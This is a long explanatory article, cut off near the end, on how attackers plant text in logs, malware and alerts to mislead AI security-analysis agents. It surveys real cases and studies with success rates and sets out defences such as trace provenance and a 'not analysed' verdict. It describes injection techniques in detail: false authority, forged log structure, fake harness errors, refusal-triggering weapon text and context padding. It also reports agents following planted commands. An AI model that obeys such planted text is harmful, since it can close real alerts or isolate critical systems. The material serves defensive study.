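# Crafted evidence against AI security-analysis agents: provenance, least privilege and trace integrity

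## AI agents that read security evidence and act on it

A security operations centre (SOC) comprises the team and systems that monitor an organisation's networks and respond to attacks. Many SOCs now also run analysis agents, which are AI systems that use a language model to examine security evidence, call other tools to gather more, and then report a conclusion or act on one. The evidence includes log entries, alerts, emails, program files and source code. Attackers write much of this material and can craft it to mislead whoever analyses it. Crafted evidence has long been a problem for human analysts, but it creates a new kind of problem for language models, which can mistake a sentence in a log entry for an instruction.

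Security operations centers (SOCs) turned to automation because they cannot read everything that reaches them. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) cites a global study in which teams received 4,484 alerts a day and ignored 67% of them. Most alerts are false alarms, but in a 2026 survey of 250 security leaders and practitioners, reported in Vectra AI's *Agentic SOC explained*, 60% said that an alert they had skipped later proved material. Ordinary office use of AI creates more alerts. For example, a coding agent that opens shells and reads credential files looks a lot like the start of a break-in. *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that monthly alerts set off by AI tools rose 685% between February and June 2026, and that 94.1% of the AI-related alerts were noise.

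### From sensor to containment

Suppose a stranger on the internet is guessing passwords for an account on a company's server. The server's login service, which is the sensor here, refuses each attempt and logs the time, source address, username and result. Another common sensor is EDR (endpoint detection and response), software on each computer that records activity and can cut the computer off from the network. Both send their records to the SIEM (security information and event management), which collects and searches the organisation's security logs and alerts. The SIEM checks incoming records against rules and raises an alert when they match. A rule might match fifty failed logins from a single address within a minute, followed by a success.

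The alerts or files then need triage, a first sorting into harmless, suspicious and malicious, which an analysis agent can do. Google sells one such agent, the Triage and Investigation Agent, which accepts alerts based on many sources, including Windows event logs and the logs of OpenSSH, a common remote-login program. Google Cloud's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent* describes its steps. By default the agent starts five minutes after the alert, so that late events can arrive. It first checks whether the alert is low-risk and, if so, ends the investigation. Otherwise it looks up addresses, domains and file fingerprints in threat-intelligence databases, finds out when the organisation's systems first saw them, reconstructs which program started which, and searches the logs for related traffic. It uses these findings to plan further searches, runs them, and plans again. An average investigation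 takes 60 seconds. The agent then gives a verdict (true or false positive), a level of confidence and a written explanation.

The last stage is containment, an action that limits an attack, such as isolating a machine, blocking an address or disabling an account. The verdict often leads to containment through a playbook, a sequence of response steps with conditions that the SOC wrote in advance. Google Cloud's *Agentic Automation* describes how the agent's verdict and confidence score can drive the later steps of a playbook. The EDR or the identity system then carries out the action. When Microsoft's security software contains a device, for instance, it blocks all communication to and from it.

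The username the stranger typed can pass through most of this path unchanged. The login service copies it into the log, the SIEM copies the log line into the alert, and the agent reads the alert as part of its input. In an ordinary set-up, none of these steps marks the username as text from a stranger.

### How much an agent may do alone

Mohsin and colleagues grade AI autonomy in a SOC on five levels, from fully manual work to full autonomy. For an attacker, the most important distinction is whether the agent only advises, acts after a human approves, or acts alone.

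As documented, Google's agent only delivers a verdict and suggests next steps, leaving the rest to analysts unless the SOC has connected the verdict to a playbook. If that playbook isolates a machine on every confident "true positive", the agent's verdict triggers containment even though the agent itself hasn't changed. Autonomy therefore has to be judged along the whole path from alert to containment.

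CrowdStrike's Charlotte AI has prebuilt agents that produce only information and recommendations by default, according to the company's *Agentic AI for the modern SOC*. Customers can then choose which actions run automatically and which need human approval. Approval is only as reliable as the approver's own review of the evidence, because an analyst who reads only the agent's summary can approve an action based on evidence that misled the agent.

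Blackpoint Cyber's AI SOC Agent, generally available since July 2026, watches Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace accounts for signs of stolen credentials and can act alone. When its confidence exceeds a set level, it suspends the account, ends its sessions and forces a password reset. The company's *Attackers Move in Seconds Defenses Often Take Hours* describes this process as having "no ticket, no approval queue". Cases below the threshold go to a human analyst. The company reports an average containment time of under two minutes. Its *The Clock Is Ticking* describes a machine-learning model that learned from a decade of analysts' decisions. The company does not call it a language model, so the product shows how autonomous such agents can be but provides no evidence about prompt injection.

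A language model does act alone in Microsoft's Phishing Triage Agent, which classifies suspicious emails that employees report. It closes the alert if it classifies the report as a false alarm, and leaves the incident open for an analyst if it classifies the email as malicious. Microsoft says that in most organisations more than 90% of reported emails are false positives, so the agent closes most of these alerts itself. According to Microsoft's documentation, a preview version does the same for some cloud alerts and for identity alerts such as password spraying, where an attacker tries a few common passwords on many accounts. An intruder who wants to stay unnoticed gains more from having an alert closed than from having a server isolated.

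Surveys suggest that most SOCs still keep a person between an AI's verdict and the resulting action. In Darktrace's *Chapter 3*, part of a 2026 survey, about six in ten security architects and threat analysts said AI in their SOC could act with human approval, roughly a quarter said it only recommends, and 9% said it could act independently. Executives were twice as likely to believe it could act independently. In Prophet Security's *State of AI in the SOC 2026*, 57% of AI users required human review of every verdict, but 30% let AI carry out low-risk actions by itself. The 9% and the 30% need not conflict, since a SOC may automate small actions and still describe its AI as supervised. Both companies sell AI for security teams, so the exact figures warrant some caution.

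The speed of attacks creates pressure to give agents more autonomy. CrowdStrike puts the fastest criminal "breakout" of 2025, the time from first access to movement onto another system, at 27 seconds, which is faster than any approval queue can respond. Microsoft's *The agentic SOC* proposes that fixed, policy-bound controls isolate devices and accounts when they detect a known attack, while a layer of agents above them investigates. In the last stage of the plan, however, agents isolate devices and contain identities themselves, under human supervision.

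### Why a language model can mistake evidence for instructions

Prompt injection is text placed in data that a language model reads, written so that the model treats it as an instruction or as trusted context. The term dates from 2022. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs and a candidate who hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the application. This is *indirect* prompt injection, because the candidate never had access to the recruiter's system. Most attacks on analysis agents are indirect, and malware authors have already begun to plant such text in their programs.

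The weakness arises because the model has no separate channel for commands. The software around the model assembles a prompt containing the developer's instructions, then the alert, then any log lines and file contents the agent's tools have fetched. The model receives all of it as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token.

SQL injection looks similar. An attacker types database commands into a web form, and the database runs them. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which send the user's input to the database separately from the command, so the database engine can never interpret the input as a command. David C argues that language models offer no way to enforce such a separation. Developers can train a model to prioritise its instructions, label untrusted text as data, or scan for known attacks. Each of these can make an attack harder,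 and researchers have measured by how much. But the underlying technology does not distinguish instructions from data, and David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully solve the problem.

David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a high-privilege program that someone with low privileges tricks into using its privileges for them. When a model can call tools, its designers should assume that an injection could do as much harm as giving the attacker those tools directly. If an analysis agent can isolate machines, they should assume that an intruder could isolate any machine the agent can.

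### Evidence that the adversary wrote

A security operations centre (SOC) has to read hostile text because its job is to examine what attackers do, whereas most applications can reject such text. A recruiter, for example, can reject any CV with hidden instructions and lose only one dishonest candidate. Attackers choose the usernames they try, the names of the files they drop, the commands they run, the web addresses they request and every word of their phishing emails. If a SOC discarded each record that contained suspicious text, attackers would hide their activity by adding suspicious text to everything they did.

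Security evidence also normally includes instructions. A phishing email contains a request to click a link, and a malicious script consists of commands. An agent has to read these instructions closely and describe them accurately without following them. A filter that removed everything resembling an instruction would also remove much of the genuine evidence. Crafted evidence need not contain instructions, since a plausible false record can mislead a model or a person.

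### An attack judged harmless, or a harmless system cut off

Crafted evidence can lead an agent to judge an attack harmless. The phishing agent then closes the alert, or the triage agent ends its investigation at the first check, and no analyst reviews the decision. The SOC may learn of the attack only when the intruder does something more noticeable, and by then the closed alert is one among thousands.

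An agent can also make the opposite mistake and cut off a system that isn't compromised. Language models tend to make this mistake even when nobody is trying to fool them. In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) gave five leading models system logs from 51 scenarios, some malicious and some benign. Several models were good at detecting stolen data leaving a machine. On the other tasks, the models frequently reported benign activity as attacks. Their explanations suggest that odd names and high volumes of activity, both of which an intruder can easily produce, caused these false alarms.

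The harm from a wrong containment depends on its target. If Blackpoint's agent suspends an innocent employee's account, the customer calls and an analyst restores it. Isolating a Tier-0 asset, a system on which the whole network depends, is more serious. If the agent isolates the server that checks everyone's identity, for example, employees cannot log in, and the people who would reverse the mistake may be locked out too. An attacker who tricks the agent into doing this causes a company-wide outage without breaking into the server.

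Tuning an agent to be more suspicious makes it miss fewer attacks but act against more uncompromised machines, and tuning it to be less suspicious does the reverse. Well-made crafted evidence can cause both harms at once by shifting blame from a compromised machine to an uncompromised one.

### The case of web-04 and dc-01

In this example, a company network has two servers. The web server, web-04, is reachable from the internet. The identity server, dc-01, checks every login on the network. An attacker has broken into web-04 but has no access to dc-01.

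The attacker uses web-04 to submit a login that is sure to fail. In the username field, the attacker types a statement that dc-01 is the source of the intrusion and must be disconnected from the network at once. The service that receives the login rejects it and logs the attempt. The service supplies the time, source address and result, but it copies the username word for word from the attacker's input. The SIEM raises an alert, which goes to an analysis agent that can search the logs and isolate any machine through the EDR.

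The agent now reads the entry, which accurately records that somebody on web-04 tried to log in with exactly that username. Only the part that reads like a finding is false. If the agent believes that part, the company loses dc-01 and the intruder keeps web-04. If the agent discards the whole entry, it loses a real sign that something is wrong on web-04. The agent can't decide from the wording alone, because attackers do break into identity servers, and a real warning about dc-01 could use much the same words.

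## Malware written to mislead the AI that analyses it

A malware author writes the whole file that the analysis agent will examine and can put text for the agent almost anywhere in it, whereas the attacker in the web-04 example could write only in a username field. Since 2025, researchers have found such text in unfinished experiments, in criminal malware and in the tools of groups they link to Russia and North Korea. The text shows what its author wanted to happen, but researchers have tested whether it works in only some of the known cases.

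### How text in a sample reaches the model

Many malware samples are scripts, which are programs in readable source code. A scanner can pass a script to the model unchanged, including the comments, the notes that programmers leave for one another. The model reads the comments along with the code, but the computer skips them when it runs the script, so the malware's author can write anything there without changing what the script does.

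The machine code of a full-sized compiled program doesn't fit in a model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can process at once. Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *ALIBI*, explain that practical systems therefore give the model only selected evidence extracted from the program. This evidence includes version details, timestamps, the names of the system functions that the program calls, and strings, which are runs of readable characters. The extractor collects strings whether or not the program ever uses them, so a malware author can get a sentence to the model just by storing it in the file.

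Attackers can also mislead an agent through a decompiler, a tool that translates machine code back into approximate source code and that analysis agents can run themselves. *Automatically Attacking Software Reverse Engineering AI Agents* (2026) describes an attack on agents that use Ghidra, a common decompiler. The researchers used an automated search to find wording that worked, then gave a program superfluous text variables that contained these instructions for the model. The variables survived compilation and reappeared in Ghidra's output, where they misled the agent about the program. They did not change how the program ran.

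Analysts also run samples in a sandbox, an isolated machine that records what a program does. The sample can put text into the names of files it creates, the messages it logs and the data it sends over the network, and the sandbox copies all of this into its report. *When Binaries Talk Back* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) distinguishes the origin of a record from the origin of its contents. A trustworthy tool can accurately record a network event even when the attacker controls every byte the event carried, as with the username in the web-04 example.

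### Text that asks for a false verdict

In early June 2025 someone in the Netherlands anonymously uploaded a Windows program to VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many malware scanners. Its author had named it Skynet. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes a string in which the author tells an AI model reading the code to forget its earlier instructions, act as a calculator and reply that it has detected no malware. The program looks like an experiment, because it sets up resources it never uses and prints the data it collects instead of sending it. Check Point Research could only speculate about the author's motives. When the researchers gave the code to OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, both models ignored the string and continued the analysis.

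In *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, Fetterman (2026) of Talos, Cisco's threat research group, traces the practice to FRUITSHELL, a short script that gives an attacker remote control of a Windows computer. The script opens with a comment telling AI models that it is a harmless prime number generator, but it contains no code for generating primes. Over the following 15 months, at least four different attackers copied the comment word for word into nine unrelated scripts. The copying shows that attackers expect language models to read their files. It is only weak evidence that the comment works, since attackers seldom learn why a scanner let a file through.

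Planted text can also expose malware. Koi, a company that checks software packages, examined a package on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript code. The package posed as an extension of a popular code checker and contained an unused string stating that the code was legitimate and tested. Koi's scanner flagged the package because of that string.

Similar text did fool two coding assistants in July 2025. For *Bypassing AI Malware Analysis with Prompt Injection*, Melo (2025) wrote a calculator program that secretly opened a remote connection for an attacker whenever the user added two numbers. Google's gemini-cli warned about the malicious code at first, but missed it after Melo put a prompt injection at the top of the file. GitHub Copilot also missed such a connection. Melo gave no success rates, and both products have changed since.

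Choi and colleagues published a more controlled test in September 2026. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro classified 35 of their 50 malicious Windows programs as malicious in their original form. When they added strings ordering the model to change its verdict, it classified none of the 35 as benign. When they instead added a detailed false description of the program as part of a security product, it classified 30 of the 35 as benign. Direct commands like the one in Skynet may therefore be the weakest way to seek a false verdict. The FRUITSHELL comment, which gives a false account of what the script does, is a little closer to the description that worked.

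### Fake errors that end the analysis

A malware author can also try to make the agent give up. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes a Mac program that steals passwords and browser data and lets its operator run commands. The program contains 38 fabricated system messages, totalling about 3.5 kilobytes. They include reports of an expired session, exhausted memory, a full disk and repeated failed operations, as well as warnings about injection vulnerabilities.

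The messages imitate the format of the harness, the software that assembles the model's prompts and runs its tools. A harness often puts markers around a file's contents to show the model where the untrusted data begins and ends, and the Gaslight text contains similar markers. If the model mistakes one for the end of the file, the messages after it appear to come from the harness. An agent that believes its disk is full has a sensible reason to stop, so the attacker doesn't need to argue that the file is safe or order the model to do anything.

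Before a harness accepts that an analysis has failed, it can check with the operating system whether memory or disk space has run out, so it doesn't need to rely on the model for this.

SentinelLABS attributes the program with high confidence to a North Korea-aligned cluster of activity, partly because Apple's built-in malware protection detects it under a family of signatures that SentinelLABS associates with North Korean attackers. The researchers examined the file without running it and did not report testing the messages on a model. They noted that no static engine on VirusTotal detected the file in June 2026, but this doesn't show that the messages work, because conventional engines match patterns in a file and do not act on its text.

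### Forbidden topics that cause a refusal

AI companies train their models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help building weapons. Many also run a guardrail, a separate safety filter that checks the model's inputs and outputs and replaces the answer with a refusal if it detects a forbidden topic. Malware authors can trigger both by mentioning such a topic in their malware.

*GuardBreaker* (2026), by the security company ESET, describes a script from an attack on a target in Ukraine. The attackers had added a comment requesting help with making a nuclear weapon. The rest of the script downloads and installs MATCHBOIL, a program that fetches further malware. Only UAC-0099, a group ESET describes as Russia-aligned, uses MATCHBOIL, so the attribution is unusually specific. *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the group has previously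 broken into networks and passed selected targets to Sandworm, hackers linked to Russia's military intelligence service. There is little evidence that the comment worked. ESET calls it an attempt, and Markovic names no scanner that it stopped.

Better evidence comes from Shai-Hulud, a worm that steals software developers' credentials and uses them to publish infected versions of their packages. Datadog Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud Goes Open Source* (2026) reports that what appears to be the worm's complete source code was on GitHub on 12 May 2026, with a note signed by TeamPCP, the criminal group that researchers hold responsible. GitHub removed the code, but other users had already copied it, so anyone could build a variant, which makes later attacks harder to attribute. According to SentinelLABS, the code already contained a string intended to stop Anthropic's Claude Code from analysing it.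 Dataminr (2026) also lists such refusal strings among TeamPCP's methods.

Cohen (2026), in *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, tested a file from a June 2026 wave of the worm. Cohen, a researcher at the software security company JFrog, found that it opened with text resembling a request for classified documents about weapon systems. Below that came the usual Shai-Hulud code, which unscrambles a hidden program and runs it. Cohen gave the same file to several models through chat websites, programming interfaces (APIs), a coding agent and software on a local computer:

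| Model, June 2026 | Result |
|---|---|
| Claude | Blocked in every mode tested |
| Gemini | Detected the malware in the chatbot; blocked over the API |
| ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local Qwen model | Detected both the malware and the planted text |

In the blocked cases, the models had begun to describe the suspicious code, and sometimes the planted text as well, when the guardrail deleted each answer and replaced it with a refusal. The models were not deceived, and a more capable model would not have helped. A guardrail that checks the whole file reacts to the planted text wherever it appears, though text at the top can also stop an agent that reads the file in order. Cohen warns that the results depend on particular settings and will change as companies adjust their guardrails.

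A related campaign, Hades, tried to make the AI give a false verdict as well as refuse. It spread in June 2026 through infected Python packages, including the machine-learning package ensmallen, and StepSecurity (2026) attributes it to the actor behind an earlier Shai-Hulud wave called Miasma. StepSecurity found instructions at the top of the malicious file for the model to ignore the code below and report the package as clean. An account quoted in Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* describes a comment containing fake system instructions and material about nuclear and biological weapons. Tom's Hardware's *New malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts* gives an anecdote of success, in which a user gave the file to Anthropic's Fable model and the chat paused, but the article calls this unscientific.

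### Padding that fills the context window

One npm package contained a file that repeated the phrase "You're absolutely right!" tens of thousands of times before the malicious script. According to ESET, the aim was to exhaust the model's context window so that the model could not practically analyse the script. At five tokens per phrase, for example, 40,000 repetitions would fill 200,000 tokens.

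What happens next depends on the harness. It may send the file anyway and receive an error. It may split the file into parts, in which case the model eventually reaches the script after more model calls. The most dangerous option is to cut the file off at a fixed length, because the model then receives only a harmless phrase, and its report of nothing malicious is accurate for that text but wrong for the file.

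Socket, a company that monitors software packages, found that the author had combined the padding with scrambled code, an injection, and comments meant to trigger safety rules. The mixture suggests that the author was trying out several methods. Neither Socket's summary nor ESET's account identifies the author or reports that a scanner missed the script.

### How often planted text works

Fetterman's research at Talos covers 84 samples from four malware families, collected between January 2025 and July 2026. In tests, the best techniques steered the result in the attacker's favour in about 35% of runs. An attacker couldn't rely on these techniques alone, but a comment takes almost no effort to add and leaves the malware's other defences in place.

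In July 2026, Santos-Grueiro tested whether text in a program could make a model propose an unsafe action that the text suggested. The study gave two models 20 small, harmless programs, each in a clean version and a version with planted text. The models proposed the unsafe action in 35 of 40 cases with planted text and in none with the clean versions. When the software presented everything from the program strictly as data, separate from the analyst's instructions, the number fell to 15 of 40.

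This is far above the zero out of 35 that Choi and colleagues found for direct commands. The models and programs differed, so the figures aren't directly comparable. The difference in tasks may also explain part of the gap. An order to call malware benign contradicts evidence available to the model, whereas a suggested next step can look like a normal part of the investigation. A model's resistance to one kind of planted text is therefore weak evidence that it will resist another.

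Fetterman argues that such text must be readable to work and is therefore always detectable. A person who reads the file will probably notice it, but automatic filters are less dependable. According to Santos-Grueiro's summary, *Investigating Detection and Obfuscation of Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) tested two filters for text inside compiled programs, a pattern-matching filter and a neural classifier, on 20 programs and showed ways to evade both.

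None of these reports names a dedicated malware scanner that passed real malware because of planted text. The nearest cases are the refusals by Claude and Gemini, which are general-purpose products. The lack of publicly reported failures is only mildly reassuring, because a scanner that wrongly passes a file raises no alert for anyone to investigate.

### Why a refusal or a crash must count as "not analysed"

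Suppose a scanner blocks a package only when the model's reply contains the word "malicious". A refusal, an error message, an empty reply or an accurate report on only the first tenth of the file doesn't contain that word, so the package gets through even though the model never judged it safe.

A refusal also carries no information about the rest of the file, and Cohen's rule is to treat it as "a null result, not a green light". The same comment about weapons can cause the same refusal whether the code below it is malware or a harmless function. If the scanner passes refused files, any attacker can get any file through by adding the comment.

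The scanner's software has to enforce this rule, since the model may be unable to answer at all. The software needs a fourth result, "not analysed", alongside harmless, suspicious and malicious. It should record "harmless" only when the model has returned a complete verdict in the expected form and the software has confirmed that the model received the whole file. Refusals, crashes, timeouts, shortened files and unreadable replies all count as "not analysed", as does a message from the agent that it had to stop because the disk was full.

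When scoring their attacks, Choi and colleagues rank an "unknown" verdict closer to benign than to suspicious, because it prompts no immediate action from an analyst. A package that the scanner could not analyse should therefore stay uninstalled, and an alert should stay open, until another method has produced an answer. For this, Cohen recommends static analysis, a sandbox or a human analyst.

"Not analysed" shouldn't automatically mean "malicious" either. Some legitimate files are too large for a context window or contain text about weapons or attacks. If an agent isolated every machine that held a file it couldn't analyse, an attacker could cut off a machine by placing such a file on it. Cohen does, however, treat text clearly addressed to an AI analyst as a warning sign, whatever verdict the model gives.

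Attackers may respond by trying to overwhelm human reviewers. ESET warns that they could cause delays by steering agents towards steps that need human review. Conventional checks can do much of the reviewers' work. The package in Cohen's sample supposedly contained only type definitions, which describe code and have no reason to run anything, but it started a program during installation. A simple rule can detect that without a language model. Socket's researchers, quoted by SC Media, say that pattern matching and behavioural rules still work against Hades. ChatGPT succeeded with the file that Claude refused, which suggests that a second model from another company can also help, but an attacker can add text aimed at that model too.

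## Instructions hidden in logs and alerts, and how far filtering stops them

An attacker can plant text in a log with only one request to a company's internet-facing server, such as a page view or a failed login, and doesn't need an account. The company's logging system then carries the text to the SIEM and on to the analysis agent. To plant text in malware, by contrast, an attacker has to get the malware onto somebody's machine or into a package registry.

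### The fields an outsider can fill

| Log field | What it normally records | How an outsider fills it |
|---|---|---|
| User agent | The browser or program that made a web request | The sending program can put any text here |
| URL | The page requested | The attacker requests an address that need not exist |
| DNS name | The name a computer looked up to find another computer | The attacker looks up an invented name on the company's public name server, or from a machine already under the attacker's control |
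| Attempted username | The account somebody tried to log in to | The attacker types anything into the login prompt |

Web forms, email headers and the domain field of a Windows login offer the same opportunity.

These fields can hold far more text than they normally do. LevelBlue's *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs* notes that the web standard sets no maximum length for the user agent. Windows documentation gives a 20-character limit for usernames, but when LevelBlue's consultant made a failed login attempt with 120 characters in both the username and domain fields, the event log kept all 240. Kerkhofs (2026), in *Log poisoning in AI agents*, found that an outsider could put nearly 15 kilobytes into the logs of OpenClaw, an AI assistant, through request headers such as the user agent.

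A web application firewall inspects requests before they reach a website and blocks those that look like attacks, but it can still log their text. AWS's *Log fields for protection pack (web ACL) traffic* shows that Amazon's firewall records a request's headers, address and query string along with the action it took, such as "allow" or "block". In a sample record from AWS's *Log examples for web ACL traffic*, the firewall blocked a request because it detected SQL injection, and the record includes the offending header value in full. Analysts need this text to know what the attacker tried, but it also reaches every program that reads the log. In the Ghostjacking demonstration, described in SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad*, an agent followed instructions from the record of a blocked request.

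A similar attack worked on Gemini Cloud Assist, which Google's customers were already using to explain log entries from software they run on its cloud. In *The Trifecta* (2025), researchers at the security company Tenable describe sending a request whose user agent contained closing brackets, so that the text after them appeared to lie outside the log entry. When a user asked for an explanation of the entry, the summary included the researchers' phishing link. The user would have seen the planted text only by expanding a hidden panel. In response, Google stopped making links in log summaries clickable. This closes one way to exploit the summary, but planted text can still influence its content.

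Planted text can also change the facts in a summary. In one of LevelBlue's demonstrations, a failed Windows login came from a machine called LEET, and the username and domain fields contained instructions to name a different machine. The model attributed the login to a workstation called PAYROLL and recommended investigating PAYROLL's supposed address. The log still listed LEET, so an analyst who opened it would have found the mistake. LevelBlue shows one response per attack from models it doesn't name, which proves the attack is possible but doesn't show how often it works.

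### Forty-eight combinations of attack, task and defence

Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, measured how often instructions hidden in logs work on gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that was already old when the study came out in May 2026. For each test they generated 200 artificial log entries, of which 120 recorded attacks such as SQL injection, password guessing and DNS tunnelling (smuggling data out through name lookups) and 80 were harmless. A program then planted text in one randomly chosen field of each malicious entry. They assumed an attacker who can send traffic to the company but has no login, does not know the prompt and never sees the model's output.

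They tried four kinds of planted text:

- a plain override, which orders the model to ignore its instructions and call the entry benign
- false authority, a note that claims to come from a SOC administrator or team lead and says the entry is approved
- forged structure, which imitates the end of the log and adds what looks like the system's own final verdict
- fake encoding, a plain override with a label in front that makes it look like encoded data

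The model had three tasks: to label an entry, to summarise it, or to recommend a response. Each task ran under four levels of defence:

- naive: the software pastes the log fields into the prompt as they are
- structured: the software puts tags around each field, and the prompt states that the field values are untrusted data
- sanitised: a keyword filter also replaces suspicious wording with a placeholder
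- constrained: the software uses the structured prompt without the keyword filter, and forces the answer into a fixed form, such as one of three labels or one of three prewritten recommendations

Four attacks, three tasks and four defences make 48 conditions.

The simplest measure is the suppression rate:

suppression rate = malicious entries labelled benign ÷ all malicious entries

The injection success rate extends this to the other tasks. For labels, it equals the suppression rate. For recommendations, it is the share of malicious entries for which the model advises doing nothing or discourages escalation. A summary counts as an attacker success if it accepts the planted instruction, leaves out the attack, or concludes, contrary to the log, that the activity was benign. With 120 malicious entries per condition, a rate of 68% means 82 successes, and the margin of error is roughly 7 to 9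 percentage points.

### False authority and forged structure

Plain overrides never succeeded in the labelling task under any defence, and their success rate in the other tasks was at most 15%. Choi and colleagues found the same pattern in compiled programs, where direct commands failed and a false description usually worked. Fake encoding never succeeded, but this is weak evidence about real encoding because the planted text was still readable.

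The other two attacks often worked. The table gives their injection success rates:

| Defence | False authority: labels | False authority: summaries | False authority: recommendations | Forged structure: labels | Forged structure: summaries | Forged structure: recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 68% | 49% | 34% | 17% | 96% | 39% |
| Structured | 15% | 44% | 11% | 17% | 75% | 37% |
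| Sanitised | 22% | 35% | 21% | 22% | 27% | 8% |
| Constrained | 33% | 24% | 20% | 16% | 38% | 10% |

The failures in the table probably come from the planted text rather than from gpt-4o-mini being bad at recognising attacks. The study has no condition without planted text, but with the fake-encoding text in the logs, the model never labelled a malicious entry benign and never left an attack out of a summary.

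Across all attacks and tasks, average success fell from 26.6% with the naive prompt to 17.3% with structure, 13.2% with sanitising and 11.8% with constrained output. These averages include two attacks that almost never work, which a competent attacker would not use. For false authority and forged structure alone, the published rates average 50.5% with the naive prompt, 33.2% with structure, 22.5% with sanitising and 23.5% with constrained output. With sanitising or constrained output, the success rate is still less than half that of the naive prompt, but about one attempt in four or five succeeds, and constrained output no longer does better than sanitising.

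Pandey and Bhujang included the 80 harmless entries to catch any defence that works by labelling everything malicious. They do not report how the model labelled those entries, so each defence's false-alarm rate is unknown.

### Why summaries are the weakest task

When a model labels a log entry, it picks from a short list, and an obvious attack signature strongly favours one answer. A summary also depends on which details the model includes and how strongly it words them, and planted text can influence both. In one example, a log entry contained an unmistakable SQL injection, but the URL also contained a forged end to the log and a benign verdict. The model summarised the entry as routine application traffic.

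With forged structure and the naive prompt, the suppression rate for summaries was 0% while the injection success rate was 96%. The summaries left the attack out, played it down or concluded that no action was needed, but hardly ever called it benign outright. Software that checks summaries for the word "benign" would have missed nearly all of these failures.

Part of the gap between the tasks comes from the scoring, which counts three kinds of failure for a summary but only one for a label. The result is just as worrying for a SOC, because a summary that omits the attack misinforms an analyst as badly as a false label does.

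### Why constrained output did worse against false authority

When the model labelled entries with false authority, the attack succeeded 22% of the time with sanitising and 33% with constrained output. Pandey and Bhujang attribute this to the keyword filter damaging the forged claim before the model reads it, whereas the output constraint acts only after the model has read the claim and given it weight.

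That does not explain why the structured prompt alone did better still, at 15%, even though it gives the model the same input as constrained output does. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that a narrow choice of answers makes the model more likely to label doubtful cases benign. A model that answers freely can write that an entry looks like an attack but carries an administrator's approval, which an analyst would investigate. That warning can disappear when the software reduces the answer to a single label.

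Constrained output prevents some harm. Gemini Cloud Assist passed a phishing link to an analyst, which an agent that can return only one of three prewritten sentences couldn't do. But the constraint controls only the form of the answer, so the agent can still wrongly label an attack "benign".

### Newer models and commercial guardrails

Pandey and Bhujang also built a simulated analyst from the results of earlier research. It predicted that plain overrides would succeed 92% of the time with the naive prompt, but their success rate against the real model was 0%. Findings about one generation of models can therefore be badly wrong for the next, and gpt-4o-mini is a poor guide to the models SOCs now use.

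In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) tested eight models in April 2026 on logs and error reports from cloud services. The models worked as debugging agents that could read logs and issue commands, and the test software intercepted every command before it ran. Shah wrote 32 planted texts and 10 harmless controls and ran each five times on every model, for 160 attack trials per model. An attack succeeded if the agent's first dangerous command matched the planted one word for word.

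| Model, April 2026 | Prompt allows fixes | Prompt forbids fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 0% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 0.6% |
| Devstral 2 | 15.6% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% |

All models received the same texts, and the gaps between the top and bottom of the table are far larger than the margins of error, so the choice of model matters. The prompt also matters, since adding one instruction to report findings and execute no fixes nearly eliminated the attack for every model except Llama.

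The planted texts that worked best looked like routine repair notes, with invented procedure numbers. GPT-4o resisted an obvious override in all five trials but ran the command from a disguised note in all five. This fits Pandey and Bhujang's result for false authority, since a repair procedure also implies that someone in charge has approved the step.

Shah ran the same texts through guardrails that scan for prompt injection. Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield flagged 1 of the 32, an open-source classifier from ProtectAI also flagged 1, and Google's Model Armor flagged none. Amazon's Bedrock guardrail did not inspect the results of tool calls, which is how an agent receives logs. The guardrails did recognise the same planted texts once Shah removed the log formatting around them. Shah's explanation is that the classifiers learned to recognise direct commands, and that timestamps, service names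 and error messages make a command look like normal operations. This weakness is especially serious for a SOC, because nearly everything its agents read has such formatting.

Spotting an attack did not always protect the agent either. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified one text as suspicious and removed the web address it would have sent data to. It then issued the rest of the planted command, which would have changed a production setting. A filter that deletes only the most obvious part of a planted text could fail in the same way.

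Shah also counted trials in which an agent issued any dangerous command, whether or not it was the planted one. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 15.6% of attack trials, but also in 18% of trials with harmless logs, so the planted text may not have caused any of the dangerous commands. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 19.4% of attack trials and in none with harmless logs, which suggests that the planted text had an effect, even though Sonnet noticed the injection in 71.9% of attack trials.

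The study measures whether agents follow hidden instructions, not whether they reach false verdicts. Shah's agents could issue any command, so the rates are an upper bound for products with tighter limits. The finding about guardrails doesn't depend on the agents' permissions, and it is the more useful result for a SOC that plans to buy such a filter.

### Planted text that waits in storage

Logs stay in a SIEM for months, and an agent may read an entry long after the attacker wrote it. *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs* (Karanjai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial models on 12,847 stored entries, 2,569 of which contained planted text. The attacks aimed to hide activity, create false alarms, extract information or take over the model's output. Without defences, they succeeded 83.4% of the time on average.

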